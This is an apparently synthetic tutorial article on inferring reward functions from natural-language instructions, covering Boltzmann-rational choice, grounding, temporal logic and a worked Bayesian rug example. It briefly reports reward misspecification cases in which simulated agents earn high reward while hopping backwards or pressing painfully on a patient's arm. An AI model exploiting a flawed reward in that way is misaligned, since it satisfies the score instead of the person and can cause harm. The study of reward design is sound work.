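# Natural-Language Instructions as Evidence About Reward

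## Rewards, trajectories and what an instruction can reveal

Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a machine infers what a person values from what they do, choose or say. Much of the work starts from demonstrations of a task or a person's choice between two behaviours. An instruction in ordinary language is also evidence of what a person values. It specifies what the machine should do, and the fact that someone bothered to give it reveals something about what they care about.

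A household robot is about to carry a cup across the living room when its owner tells it "avoid the rug". The robot could just plan a path that stays off the rug. It could also consider why the owner gave the instruction. The owner presumably minds having wheels on the rug, and if so, the robot has learned something it can use in the bedroom, where there is a different rug and nobody has given any instruction.

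Instruction following means doing what someone asks, while reward learning means working out what they care about. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". An assistant that only follows instructions books that flight, while one that also learns from the sentence infers that the traveller may generally prefer JetBlue, which helps when the traveller next chooses from a different list of flights.

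Some recent robot experiments test for this carry-over. In *Pack It My Way* (2026), a robot put an object in a default place and a resident corrected it through a human expert or a voice agent. The system stored the correction as a relation to two other objects. The experimenters then moved those two objects, so that the old coordinates would be wrong, and had the robot place the corrected object using the stored relation. In the user study of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections to align a robot arm with a preference the researchers had assigned, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A correction could fix the arm's immediate behaviour without teaching the robot the right preference, and the error appeared only when the surroundings changed at a later stage.

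### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment: where the robot stands, where the rug lies, whether the cup is full. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving one square to the left. A *trajectory*, written ξ, is a finite sequence of states and actions, for instance the whole trip from the kitchen door to the sofa. A *reward function* r gives each trajectory a number that says how good it is for the person. (Many textbooks attach a reward to every single step. Adding up the steps then gives the reward of the trajectory.)

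Researchers often assume that the reward is linear:

$$r(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

Here Φ(ξ) is a list of measurable features of the trajectory, and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the only features are the number of rug squares the robot enters and the number of steps it takes. One owner dislikes a rug square exactly as much as an extra step, so θ = (−1, −1). A second owner does not care about the rug, so θ = (0, −1).

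| Path | Rug squares | Steps | Reward for the owner who minds the rug | Reward for the owner who does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 3 | 6 | −9 | −6 |
| Around the rug | 0 | 8 | −8 | −8 |

The first owner prefers the path around and the second prefers the path across. The weights also determine which path is better in cases neither owner has considered. If the detour took ten extra steps instead of two, even the first owner would rather have the robot cross the rug, since crossing three rug squares is only as bad as taking three extra steps. A robot that knows θ can work out how many extra steps are worth taking to stay off the rug, but the words "avoid the rug" don't include that information.

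### Why people struggle to write rewards down

People are bad at specifying θ, even when they do it for a living, so asking the owner for it is an unreliable substitute for inferring it.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can) to write a reward for a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The experts chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best strategy under the reward solved the task for 25 of the 30 experts when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the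 experts failed to encode the task in general.

One expert gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. These rewards seem to rank the situations sensibly, but they make drinking forever the best strategy, because the agent maximises a sum over time and can collect 0.3 on every step by standing at the water. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts designed their rewards by judging how good each situation was in isolation.

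Seven of those 30 were undergraduates, and everyone had only an hour, so the study may somewhat overstate the difficulty. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, recruited 11 practitioners with advanced degrees and had them tune the eight weights of a linear reward for a simulated lunar lander. The five who worked without special help adjusted their weights about 50 times each, and landers trained with those weights landed on the target pad in 20% of test runs. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences between pairs of landings. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their landers hit the pad in 63% of runs. The groups were tiny, but tuning the weights took a lot of work in both.

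Language models can now write and revise reward code, and their rewards often outperform human-written ones. This speeds up the search for a reward, but a high score still doesn't guarantee good behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on standard simulated tasks that come with their own grading rewards, some of which leave out part of what makes behaviour good. The researchers scripted one humanoid to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned at least 75% of the available reward on tasks that called for walking or crawling. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, even though it at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

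The usual failure is leaving things out, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, trace back to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and family. In their own example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works wherever she tests it, but she never imagined lava, so the reward has no sensible value for it and the robot may drive straight into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as an observation about what Alice wants, made with certain environments in mind. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour where she tested it, so the robot should allow for that possibility and avoid lava.

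If even an explicit reward function is only evidence about what its author wants, an instruction can hardly be more than that, and methods for interpreting one may also work for the other.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The oldest version of that machinery, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. It is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. Driving suits this method because, as Abbeel and Ng point out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drivers can demonstrate how they balance several aims at once but would struggle to write down the trade-offs. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey used more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxis to fit weights on road features such as road type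 and number of lanes. The fitted model could then recommend routes that used some of the drivers' own tricks for avoiding traffic.

Demonstrations are fundamentally limited as evidence about reward because a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal. Abbeel and Ng's method may never find the expert's reward, but it produces behaviour that scores nearly as well as the expert's on that unknown reward. This guarantee is less reassuring once the robot leaves the setting of the demonstrations, because two rewards that make the same behaviour optimal in the living room can make different behaviour optimal in the bedroom.

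Language can help separate the candidate rewards. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives the example of a person who demonstrates a movement to a robot arm and adds "Stay away from my laptop". The demonstrated path has many properties that might matter, such as its height above the table or its distance from the person, and the sentence points to the one that does. The paper also treats language alone as insufficient, since people's instructions are often vague.

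With many rewards still in the running, a single best guess throws information away. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore have the machine hold a probability distribution over reward functions and update it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid e) \propto P(e \mid r)\, P(r)$$

P(r) is the *prior*, how plausible the reward r was before the evidence e. P(e | r) is the *likelihood*, how probable that evidence would be if r were the person's true reward. The *posterior*, the new belief, is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all candidate rewards add up to one. A reward becomes more plausible when it makes the evidence more probable than its rivals do. The method therefore depends on the likelihood, which is a model of how people with a given reward behave.

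### Choosing noisily

A perfectly rational person would always choose the best option, and one slip would then rule out that person's true reward for good. Most work in the field assumes something more forgiving, *Boltzmann-rational choice*, in which an option's probability grows exponentially with its value. For a choice between two trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂ the formula is

$$P(\xi_1 \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_1))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_1)) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_2))}$$

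The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare.

If β = 1 for both owners, the owner who minds the rug values the path around at −8 and the path across at −9, a difference of one, and so picks the path around with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The owner who does not mind picks it with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. Suppose the robot thinks each kind of owner is equally likely, shows its owner both paths, and sees the owner pick the path around. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this owner minds the rug rises from 0.5 to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86. With β = 3, the same choice would raise it above 0.99. With β = 0.1, it would rise only to about 0.54, because the owner would choose almost at random and the choice would give the robot almost no information.

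As β goes to infinity, the choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen path is at least as good as the other. If the weight on steps is fixed at −1, a preference for the path around means that the weight on rug squares is at most −2/3, so the robot discards all higher values.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The one with maximum entropy, which builds in no further assumptions, is the Boltzmann formula, with a single β for each ε. The larger the shortfall, the smaller the β. In the rug example, β = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of about 0.27 units of reward for an owner who minds the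 rug.

The derivation shows that the formula is a modest guess when all one knows is the average shortfall. It does not show that people's errors follow the formula, which also has known problems. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) stresses that one can infer only the product of β and the scale of the reward from choices. An owner with weights twice as large and a β half as large would make the same choices, so no one can say how rational a person is without first fixing the units of reward.

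A second problem is that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. If we add a third path nearly identical to the path around the rug, the chance that the first owner takes one of the two detours rises from 0.73 to about 0.84, though nothing of substance has changed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) raises a different objection, to using one fixed β for all of a person's judgements. It proposes varying β so that judgements probably distorted by bias count for less.

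### The reward of a sentence

In all of these cases, the person demonstrates a trajectory or picks one from a pair, and the robot can calculate the reward each candidate reward function gives it. The owner who says "avoid the rug" has produced a string of words. Reward functions assign numbers to trajectories, not to words, so the robot has no reward from which to calculate the instruction's likelihood. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by asking what the reward of the sentence "Do not go over the water" is.

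Their answer has two parts. The first is the *choice set*, the options from which the person chose, whether or not anyone listed them. The second is a *grounding function*, ψ, which maps each option to robot behaviour, either one trajectory or a probability distribution over several. An option's value is the value of the behaviour it maps to, so the person's choice among options is evidence about reward in the same way as a choice among trajectories.

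Their off-switch example shows why this is useful. Pressing a button has no reward of its own either, but the person who presses it had the option of leaving it alone. Pressing it maps to a trajectory in which the robot acts as it did up to that moment and then stays put, while leaving it alone maps to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The press therefore amounts to a comparison between the two, and the robot learns that what it was about to do was worse than stopping. Alice's written reward fits the same scheme. Her options are the rewards she could have written, and each maps to the behaviour it would cause in the environments she had in mind.

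When a person compares two trajectories on a screen, the robot knows what the options are and which trajectory each one refers to. With an instruction, the robot has to work out both. It doesn't know what else the owner might have said, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about unseen options can lead to a worse inference about the reward. Grounding the instruction in trajectories is no easier, because several can fit the same words. A robot told to "avoid the rug" could follow the left wall, follow the right wall, or never leave the kitchen.

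## Which behaviour an instruction describes

The *consistent set* G(λ) of an instruction λ contains every trajectory that complies with it. For "avoid the rug", it includes both wall-hugging routes and staying in the kitchen. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) also treats a task as a subset of all trajectories, which makes requirements easy to combine. The consistent set of "avoid the rug and bring the cup" is the overlap of the sets for "avoid the rug" and "bring the cup", and replacing "and" with "or" gives their union.

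The robot still has to derive a single value for the instruction from this set. If it picked one compliant trajectory, such as the route along the left wall, it would treat the instruction as evidence that the owner likes the left wall, which the owner never mentioned.

The robot could also keep the whole set and value it by its best member. A vaguer instruction would then never be worth less than a precise one. *Imperatives, Logic of* (Vranas, 2010) discusses Ross's paradox, the puzzle of whether "Post the letter or burn it" follows from "Post the letter". Anyone who posts the letter complies with both instructions, and both have the same best outcome, but nobody who wants a letter posted would give the longer one. If posting is worth 1 and burning −10, the longer instruction is worth −4.5 when its two outcomes are averaged equally, and the shorter one is worth 1.

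An average needs weights, which is why the grounding function ψ has to supply a probability distribution here. The simplest one gives every trajectory in the consistent set the same probability:

$$\psi(\lambda) = \mathrm{Unif}(G(\lambda)), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)] = \frac{1}{|G(\lambda)|} \sum_{\xi \in G(\lambda)} r(\xi)$$

The right-hand side is the *expected reward of the instruction*. Jeon and colleagues use this grounding for language and mention that other distributions are possible.

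### The trouble with counting

Suppose reaching the sofa gives a reward of b, staying put gives 0, and steps don't affect the reward. If "avoid the rug" covers two trajectories, staying put and going round the rug to the sofa, its expected reward is 0.5b. If we instead list nine variants of the route round the rug, some closer to the wall and some with a pause on the way, the expected reward becomes 0.9b, although the room and the owner's wishes haven't changed.

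Boltzmann-rational choice has the same weakness with near-duplicate paths, and Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested it on people. Given two equally long routes round an obstacle, 47.5% of participants went left. Another 37 people saw the same map with two extra routes on the right, and 41% of them went left. The Boltzmann formula predicted 23%. Bobu and colleagues' own model, which discounts a trajectory for having many similar neighbours, predicted 47.5%, and the data did not differ significantly from that. These people were choosing paths, not interpreting sentences, and the sample was small, but the correction carries over to grounding:

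$$\psi(\xi \mid \lambda) \propto \frac{\mathbb{1}[\xi \in G(\lambda)]}{\sum_{\xi' \in G(\lambda)} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

The symbol 𝟙[…] is 1 if the trajectory complies and 0 otherwise, and s measures similarity, from 1 for trajectories with identical features to almost 0 for very different ones. Nine detours with identical features now share the weight of a single option, which brings the expected reward back to 0.5b. But someone has to choose the features, and if distance from the wall is one of them, the nine detours start to count separately again.

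Realistic sets are far more lopsided than this. A robot with five actions (four directions and waiting) and ten steps has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, action sequences. If the sofa is four squares across and four squares up, only 5,670 of those sequences end at the sofa, even on an open floor. But the robot can avoid the rug just by staying within a two-by-two patch of bare floor at the start, which it can do in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. The uniform grounding therefore values "avoid the rug" at less than a tenth of b, while "go to the sofa" gets the full b, minus whatever the owner loses when the robot crosses the rug. Under this grounding, an owner would have little reason to give a prohibition, even if they hated having wheels on the rug.

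Jeon and colleagues avoid this result in their illustration, apparently by accident. Their text defines the consistent set of "Avoid the rug" as all trajectories that do not enter the rug, but their figure shows only those that also run from the start to the goal, so it in effect grounds "go to the goal and avoid the rug". In the sofa example, this restriction raises the expected reward from 0.5b to b, and adding variants of the detour no longer changes it.

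That reading is sensible when the owner calls out to a robot already on an errand, but it also determines what the robot can learn. If every instruction the owner might have given leads to the goal, reaching it adds the same b to each, and the robot can learn nothing about b from the owner's choice among them. If the restriction applies only to "avoid the rug", the same words become evidence that the owner wants the robot at the goal. A designer who relies on the errand should therefore write it into the model, where others can see and dispute it.

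### Better weights

The uniform grounding amounts to letting a robot act at random and throwing out every run that breaks the instruction. Most of its trouble comes from the random acting, which a more sensible default distribution p₀ can replace:

$$\psi(\xi \mid \lambda) = \frac{p_0(\xi)\, \mathbb{1}[\xi \in G(\lambda)]}{\sum_{\xi' \in G(\lambda)} p_0(\xi')}$$

One choice for p₀ is p₀(ξ) ∝ exp(β₀ r₀(ξ)), where r₀ is a default reward, such as one for reaching the goal quickly. β₀ sets how reliably the robot pursues this default and is separate from the speaker's β. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same distribution to infer a prohibition from a default reward and people's demonstrations. They look for the prohibition that best explains why people passed up routes with higher default reward.

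The default reward must be strong enough to outweigh the greater number of aimless sequences. On the open floor, these outnumber successful ones by about 1,700 to 1, so β₀b must be at least ln 1,700, or about 7.4, for half of the probability to fall on sequences that reach the sofa. The default reward is also a guess about the reward the robot is trying to learn. If it leaves out the owner's dislike of noise, most of the probability will fall on fast, noisy routes, and the robot will interpret the instruction as a request for them.

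The robot can instead use its own planner, and map the instruction to whatever it would do if it planned under that instruction:

$$\psi(\xi \mid \lambda) = \pi(\xi \mid \lambda)$$

Jeon and colleagues ground written rewards in this way. This can give a different result from filtering a default. If the robot's usual route always crosses the rug, discarding the runs that break the instruction leaves no runs, whereas a planner told to stay off the rug will find the detour. However, this grounding assumes that the speaker can foresee the planner's behaviour. An owner who has never seen the robot squeeze past the bookcase did not consider the bookcase when choosing those words.

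### Vague and ambiguous words

"Carry the cup slowly" and "stay near the table" have no sharp line between compliance and violation. A degree of compliance g_λ(ξ), anywhere from 0 to 1, can take the place of the yes-or-no test:

$$\psi(\xi \mid \lambda) \propto p_0(\xi)\, g_\lambda(\xi)$$

One way to choose g comes from linguistics. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) describes an account in which "tall" means taller than some threshold t, and neither speaker nor hearer is sure what t is. The degree of compliance is then the probability that the trajectory falls on the right side of the threshold. If the limit for "near the table" is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, a path that stays within 0.6 metres of the table complies to degree 0.9, and one that strays to 1.2 metres complies to degree 0.3.

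Ambiguity is a different problem. In a flat with two rugs, "avoid the rug" has two quite distinct readings, and a compromise between them would be useless. (Researchers do not use these words consistently. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) complains that the field defines the problem in contradictory ways.) The robot can ground each reading k separately and weight it by its probability:

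$$\psi(\xi \mid \lambda) = \sum_k P(k \mid \lambda)\, \psi_k(\xi)$$

### Instructions as formulas

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for describing how things unfold over time, and it can fix the consistent set exactly. A labelling function L lists what is true in each state, such as "on the rug" or "at the sofa", and so turns a trajectory into a sequence of lists. The formula φ_λ that translates the instruction is either true or false of that sequence:

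$$G(\lambda) = \{\xi : L(\xi) \models \varphi_\lambda\}$$

The formula ◇p holds if p is true at some step, and □p holds if p is true at every step. "Go to the sofa" becomes ◇sofa and "avoid the rug" becomes □¬rug, where ¬ means "not". Joining them as ◇sofa ∧ □¬rug makes both requirements explicit. Formulas can also express order, so "go to the sofa, then the door" becomes ◇(sofa ∧ ◇door). The formula only determines which trajectories comply, so the robot still needs weights for them.

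Even a plain prohibition can be formalised wrongly. If the robot starts on the rug, □¬rug is false from the first step, so nothing the robot does can comply. The natural repair is ◇□¬rug, "at some point, off the rug for good". But in the version of the logic for finite trajectories, which Bacchiani (2026) sets out in full in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, this formula holds whenever the last state is off the rug, so the robot may roll about on the rug until then. The formula rug U □¬rug, where U means "until", at least forbids the robot to return once it has left.

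Formulas apply to whole trajectories, whereas many rewards score each step separately. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that there are tasks that no step-by-step reward can express. Suppose a robot makes two trips, each by lift or by stairs, and its owner says "take the lift at most once". Three of the four combinations are acceptable. If a reward adds up over the trips and makes those three equally good, it must value the lift and the stairs equally on each trip, so it makes taking the lift twice just as good.

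Translation into formulas now works well for simple commands. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula. On commands for a mine rover, Claude Opus 5.5 got 97% right and GPT-6 Astra 96%. On a set of nested formulas about colours, they got 74% and 73%. Schön and colleagues' own translator, which is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, works by answering questions such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid, and which one. It got 95% of the rover commands and 66% of the nested formulas right.

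### Conditionals

Logicians usually read "if it rains, close the window" as a statement that is false only if it rains and the window stays open, so every dry day counts as compliance. According to Vranas, if it does not rain, one has neither satisfied nor violated the instruction but *avoided* it. Some philosophers reject this third category.

The two-valued reading has an odd side effect when probabilities are added. Suppose that it rains half the time and that the robot by default closes the window half the time, whatever the weather, so that the four combinations are equally likely. The instruction rules out rain with an open window, and only one of the three remaining combinations includes rain. The probability of rain therefore drops from a half to a third, even though asking for a closed window doesn't affect the weather.

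The philosopher Kit Fine provides a way out in a series of papers on the logic of imperatives. What complies with a conditional imperative, in Fine's account, is a plan that assigns actions to circumstances. The environment determines the weather w, and the instruction constrains only the robot's response to it:

$$\psi(\xi \mid \lambda) = \sum_w P(w)\, \psi(\xi \mid w, \lambda)$$

Rain keeps its probability of a half, and the robot closes the window whenever it rains.

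Sometimes the robot controls whether an instruction's condition is met. Bacchiani describes a gridworld in which an agent must reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a reset square if it has stepped on a certain trigger square. Two eight-move paths comply, one by stepping on the trigger and then resetting, the other by never touching the trigger. Bacchiani measures the second kind of compliance, which is vacuous, as the share of successful runs that would still comply if resetting were impossible. Whether vacuous compliance matters depends on what the owner wants. A robot told "if you spill something, wipe it up" does well never to spill anything, but an owner who says "if you hear the doorbell, answer it" probably doesn't want the robot to comply by staying where it can't hear the bell.

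Conditionals in ordinary speech also have unspoken exceptions, and Fine calls such conditionals *defeasible*. Someone who says "if it rains, take an umbrella" may not mean it to apply in a strong wind, but the formula □(rain → umbrella) requires an umbrella whenever it rains, even in a strong wind.

Language models can also reverse conditionals. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, found that models handled most requirements well but often reversed the if-then in one of them. Such a reversal can make a robot do the wrong thing. For example, "if the floor is wet, stay off the rug" becomes "if you are off the rug, the floor is wet", which a robot can satisfy while the floor is dry only by being on the rug.

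### Standing rules and one-off requests

"Close the window" asks for something once, written ◇closed (closed at some point), while "keep the window closed" sets a rule, written □closed (always closed). Many sentences could mean either. The system in *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) translated an instruction of the form "if p, then q within 12 to 50 time units" into □(p → ◇[12,50] q), a rule that applies every time p occurs. That is probably right for a machine specification, but a person who says "if the post has come, bring it up" may mean only this morning.

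A robot need not commit to one reading. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) splits a task formula into what must always hold, what must happen at some point, and the order in which things must happen, and infers a probability distribution over such formulas from demonstrations. A robot could treat a sentence the same way, assigning probability to one grounding as a rule and another as a single request. Even then, □ extends only to the end of the trajectory, so on a ten-minute trip "avoid the rug today" and "never go on the rug" have the same consistent set, even though the speaker means them to apply for different lengths of time.

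### Comparatives

"Move further from the stove" has no consistent set until someone supplies a reference trajectory ξ_ref to compare with. If a person says it while a robot arm is moving, the obvious reference is the arm's current path. *Masked IRL* uses the shortest path from start to goal as the reference when it interprets a demonstration and the comment that comes with it. With d(ξ) as the closest distance to the stove,

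$$G(\lambda, \xi_{\text{ref}}) = \{\xi : d(\xi) > d(\xi_{\text{ref}})\}$$

This set contains a path one millimetre further out and also a path that leaves the kitchen. Jeon and colleagues ground a physical push on a robot arm by finding the trajectory closest to the original that includes the change, and a similar rule suits comparatives:

$$\psi(\lambda) = \arg\min_{\xi} \|\xi - \xi_{\text{ref}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\xi) \ge d(\xi_{\text{ref}}) + \delta$$

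Words such as "slightly" hint at the margin δ. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a language model to turn "faster" or "gentler" into a multiplier on the current speed or force, and to adjust the size of that multiplier for phrases like "just a bit faster". Other comparatives don't even specify the feature. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) includes both "Move slower" and "Lift the cube better", and a robot can ground the second only if it already has some measure of good lifting.

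### Instructions that nobody can carry out

No behaviour satisfies "Put the keyboard inside the cup", so its consistent set is empty and the uniform grounding divides by zero. The example comes from *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or ask about. Some are contradictory ("Give me the red wooden block without touching it") and some require a sense the robot lacks ("Does the orange smell bad?"). "Turn off the monitor" has a false premise when the monitor is already off, but its consistent set is not empty, because doing nothing complies.

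The best model held back on only 39% of these instructions, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a planner made for robots, did so on 16.5%. Better prompting raised the robot planner's rate to 93.6%. Every instruction in the benchmark called for holding back, so that figure does not measure how often the same prompts would make a robot hold back on a request it should carry out.

Reward learning can still use an impossible instruction. People choose their words for the effect they expect them to have, so ψ should describe the behaviour the speaker had in mind, even if the robot cannot produce it. Someone who asks a robot to turn off a monitor that is already off has shown that they want it off.

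## How comparing instructions yields a belief about the reward

Once the grounding function ψ gives every instruction an expected reward, the owner's words amount to a choice among options with known values. Jeon and colleagues model that choice with the same Boltzmann formula that describes a person picking between two paths. If λ* is the instruction the owner gave and Λ is the choice set, someone with reward r gives λ* with probability

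$$P(\lambda^* \mid r, \Lambda) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda^*)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

The numerator is the exponential of β times the expected reward of λ*. The denominator sums the same exponential over every instruction in the choice set, including λ*, so the probabilities add up to one.

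Because of the denominator, a high score for λ* is not evidence for a candidate reward if every other instruction scores just as high under that reward. For example, adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood into a belief:

$$P(r \mid \lambda^*, \Lambda) = \frac{P(\lambda^* \mid r, \Lambda)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(\lambda^* \mid r', \Lambda)\, P(r')}$$

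### Deriving the exponential

Jeon and colleagues' derivation of the Boltzmann formula from satisficing also works for instructions. Fix one reward r and write v(λ) for the expected reward of λ. A speaker who falls short of the best instruction by ε on average satisfies

$$\sum_{\lambda} P(\lambda)\, v(\lambda) = \max_{\lambda} v(\lambda) - \varepsilon$$

To find the distribution P that has the highest entropy, −Σ P(λ) ln P(λ), under this constraint, attach a multiplier β to the constraint and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to each P(λ) to zero:

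$$-\ln P(\lambda) - 1 + \beta\, v(\lambda) + \mu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\lambda) = e^{\mu - 1}\, e^{\beta v(\lambda)}$$

The factor with μ only rescales the probabilities, which leaves the Boltzmann formula. If ε equals the shortfall of a speaker who picks at random, β is zero. If ε is larger, β is negative, meaning the speaker tends to choose badly.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* collects several other derivations of the same formula. In one, the speaker misjudges each option's value by an independent random error, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the option that seems best. Independent errors are implausible for sentences like "avoid the rug" and "stay off the rug", since anyone who misjudges one will probably misjudge the other in the same way.

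### The rug example in full

Jeon and colleagues sketch which rewards remain possible after "Avoid the rug", but a reviewer of their paper wanted to see the actual probabilities. With two features, the calculation is short. The robot can stay where it is, go across the rug to the goal, or go round the rug to the goal. The reward is

$$r(\xi) = -a \cdot \text{rug}(\xi) + b \cdot \text{goal}(\xi)$$

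where rug is 1 if the robot crosses the rug and goal is 1 if it reaches the goal. The owner could have given three instructions, each with a uniform grounding:

| Instruction | Trajectories it covers | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Avoid the rug" | stay, round | b/2 |
| "Go to the goal" | across, round | b − a/2 |
| "Stay" | stay | 0 |

The robot considers three kinds of owner equally likely. One minds the rug and wants the robot at the goal, (a, b) = (2, 1). One wants it at the goal and doesn't care about the rug, (0, 1). The last minds the rug and doesn't care about the goal, (2, 0). With β = 2, the three exponentials are e^b, e^(2b − a) and 1. The robot hears "avoid the rug":

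| Owner (a, b) | "Avoid the rug" | "Go to the goal" | "Stay" | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.718 | 1 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.447 |
| (0, 1) | 2.718 | 7.389 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.190 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.468 | 0.363 |

The first two owners value "avoid the rug" equally, at half a unit. The robot can tell them apart only because the second owner could have given a much better instruction. But hearing this one instruction reduces the robot's uncertainty by less than a tenth of a bit, compared with a full bit for the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

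### What the robot should do with the belief

A robot that maximises expected reward only needs the average weights because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, planning with a distribution over linear rewards gives the same plan as planning with its mean. The instruction raises the average a from 1.33 to 1.62 and lowers the average b from 0.67 to 0.64. Going round then has an expected reward of 0.64, compared with 0 for staying and −0.98 for going across, so the robot goes round.

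The robot would have gone round anyway, but what it learned from the instruction changes what it does in another room. Suppose an errand in the bedroom is worth 3, and going round the bedroom rug reduces that by 1.5. Before the instruction, the robot expected crossing the rug to be worth 3 − 1.33 = 1.67, more than the 1.5 left after a detour, so it would have crossed. After the instruction, it expects crossing to be worth only 1.38, so it takes the detour.

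If the owner says "stay", the same arithmetic gives a posterior of 0.275, 0.117 and 0.608, and the average b drops to 0.39. That is still positive, so a robot that treats the instruction purely as evidence goes round to the goal despite having been told to stay. The prior is at fault, because none of its three possible owners would lose anything if the robot reached the goal. Staying is therefore not strictly best under any of the candidates, and no instruction can make the robot believe that it is.

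Averaging also hides how unsure the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a cautious alternative, in which the robot samples rewards from its belief and picks the trajectory with the best worst-case result across the samples. Suppose going round drains the battery a little, which lowers the reward by 0.1. After "avoid the rug", going round still has an average value of 0.54, but in the worst case the owner doesn't care about the goal and the trip loses 0.1, so the cautious robot stays put.

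This caution depends on an arbitrary zero point. If the robot measures every reward relative to going round instead of staying, then going round scores 0 and staying loses 0.9 in the worst case, so the cautious robot goes round. Shifting the zero never changes the choice of a robot that maximises the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as readily as bad ones, and they expect asking the person follow-up questions to be an important remedy.

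### As β grows

As β goes to infinity, the speaker always gives an instruction with the highest expected reward, and the likelihood turns into a list of inequalities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda^*)}[r(\xi)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(\lambda)}[r(\xi)] \quad \text{for all } \lambda \in \Lambda$$

For "avoid the rug", the comparison with "stay" gives b/2 ≥ 0, and the comparison with "go to the goal" gives b/2 ≥ b − a/2, which simplifies to a ≥ b. Together, these give a ≥ b ≥ 0, so the owner is willing for the robot to reach the goal and minds the rug at least as much as they want the robot at the goal.

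The second conclusion is stronger than most people would draw from the words, because the consistent set includes "stay". An owner who says "avoid the rug" then risks the robot never setting off, and accepts that risk only if wheels on the rug would be at least as bad as staying put. If the robot is already on an errand, and "avoid the rug" covers only the route around it, the instruction is worth b and the inequalities weaken to a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. With β = 2, the posterior would be 0.457, 0.272 and 0.272. The reviewer was right to ask why the grounding has to be uniform, because changing it can remove a conclusion about the owner's values.

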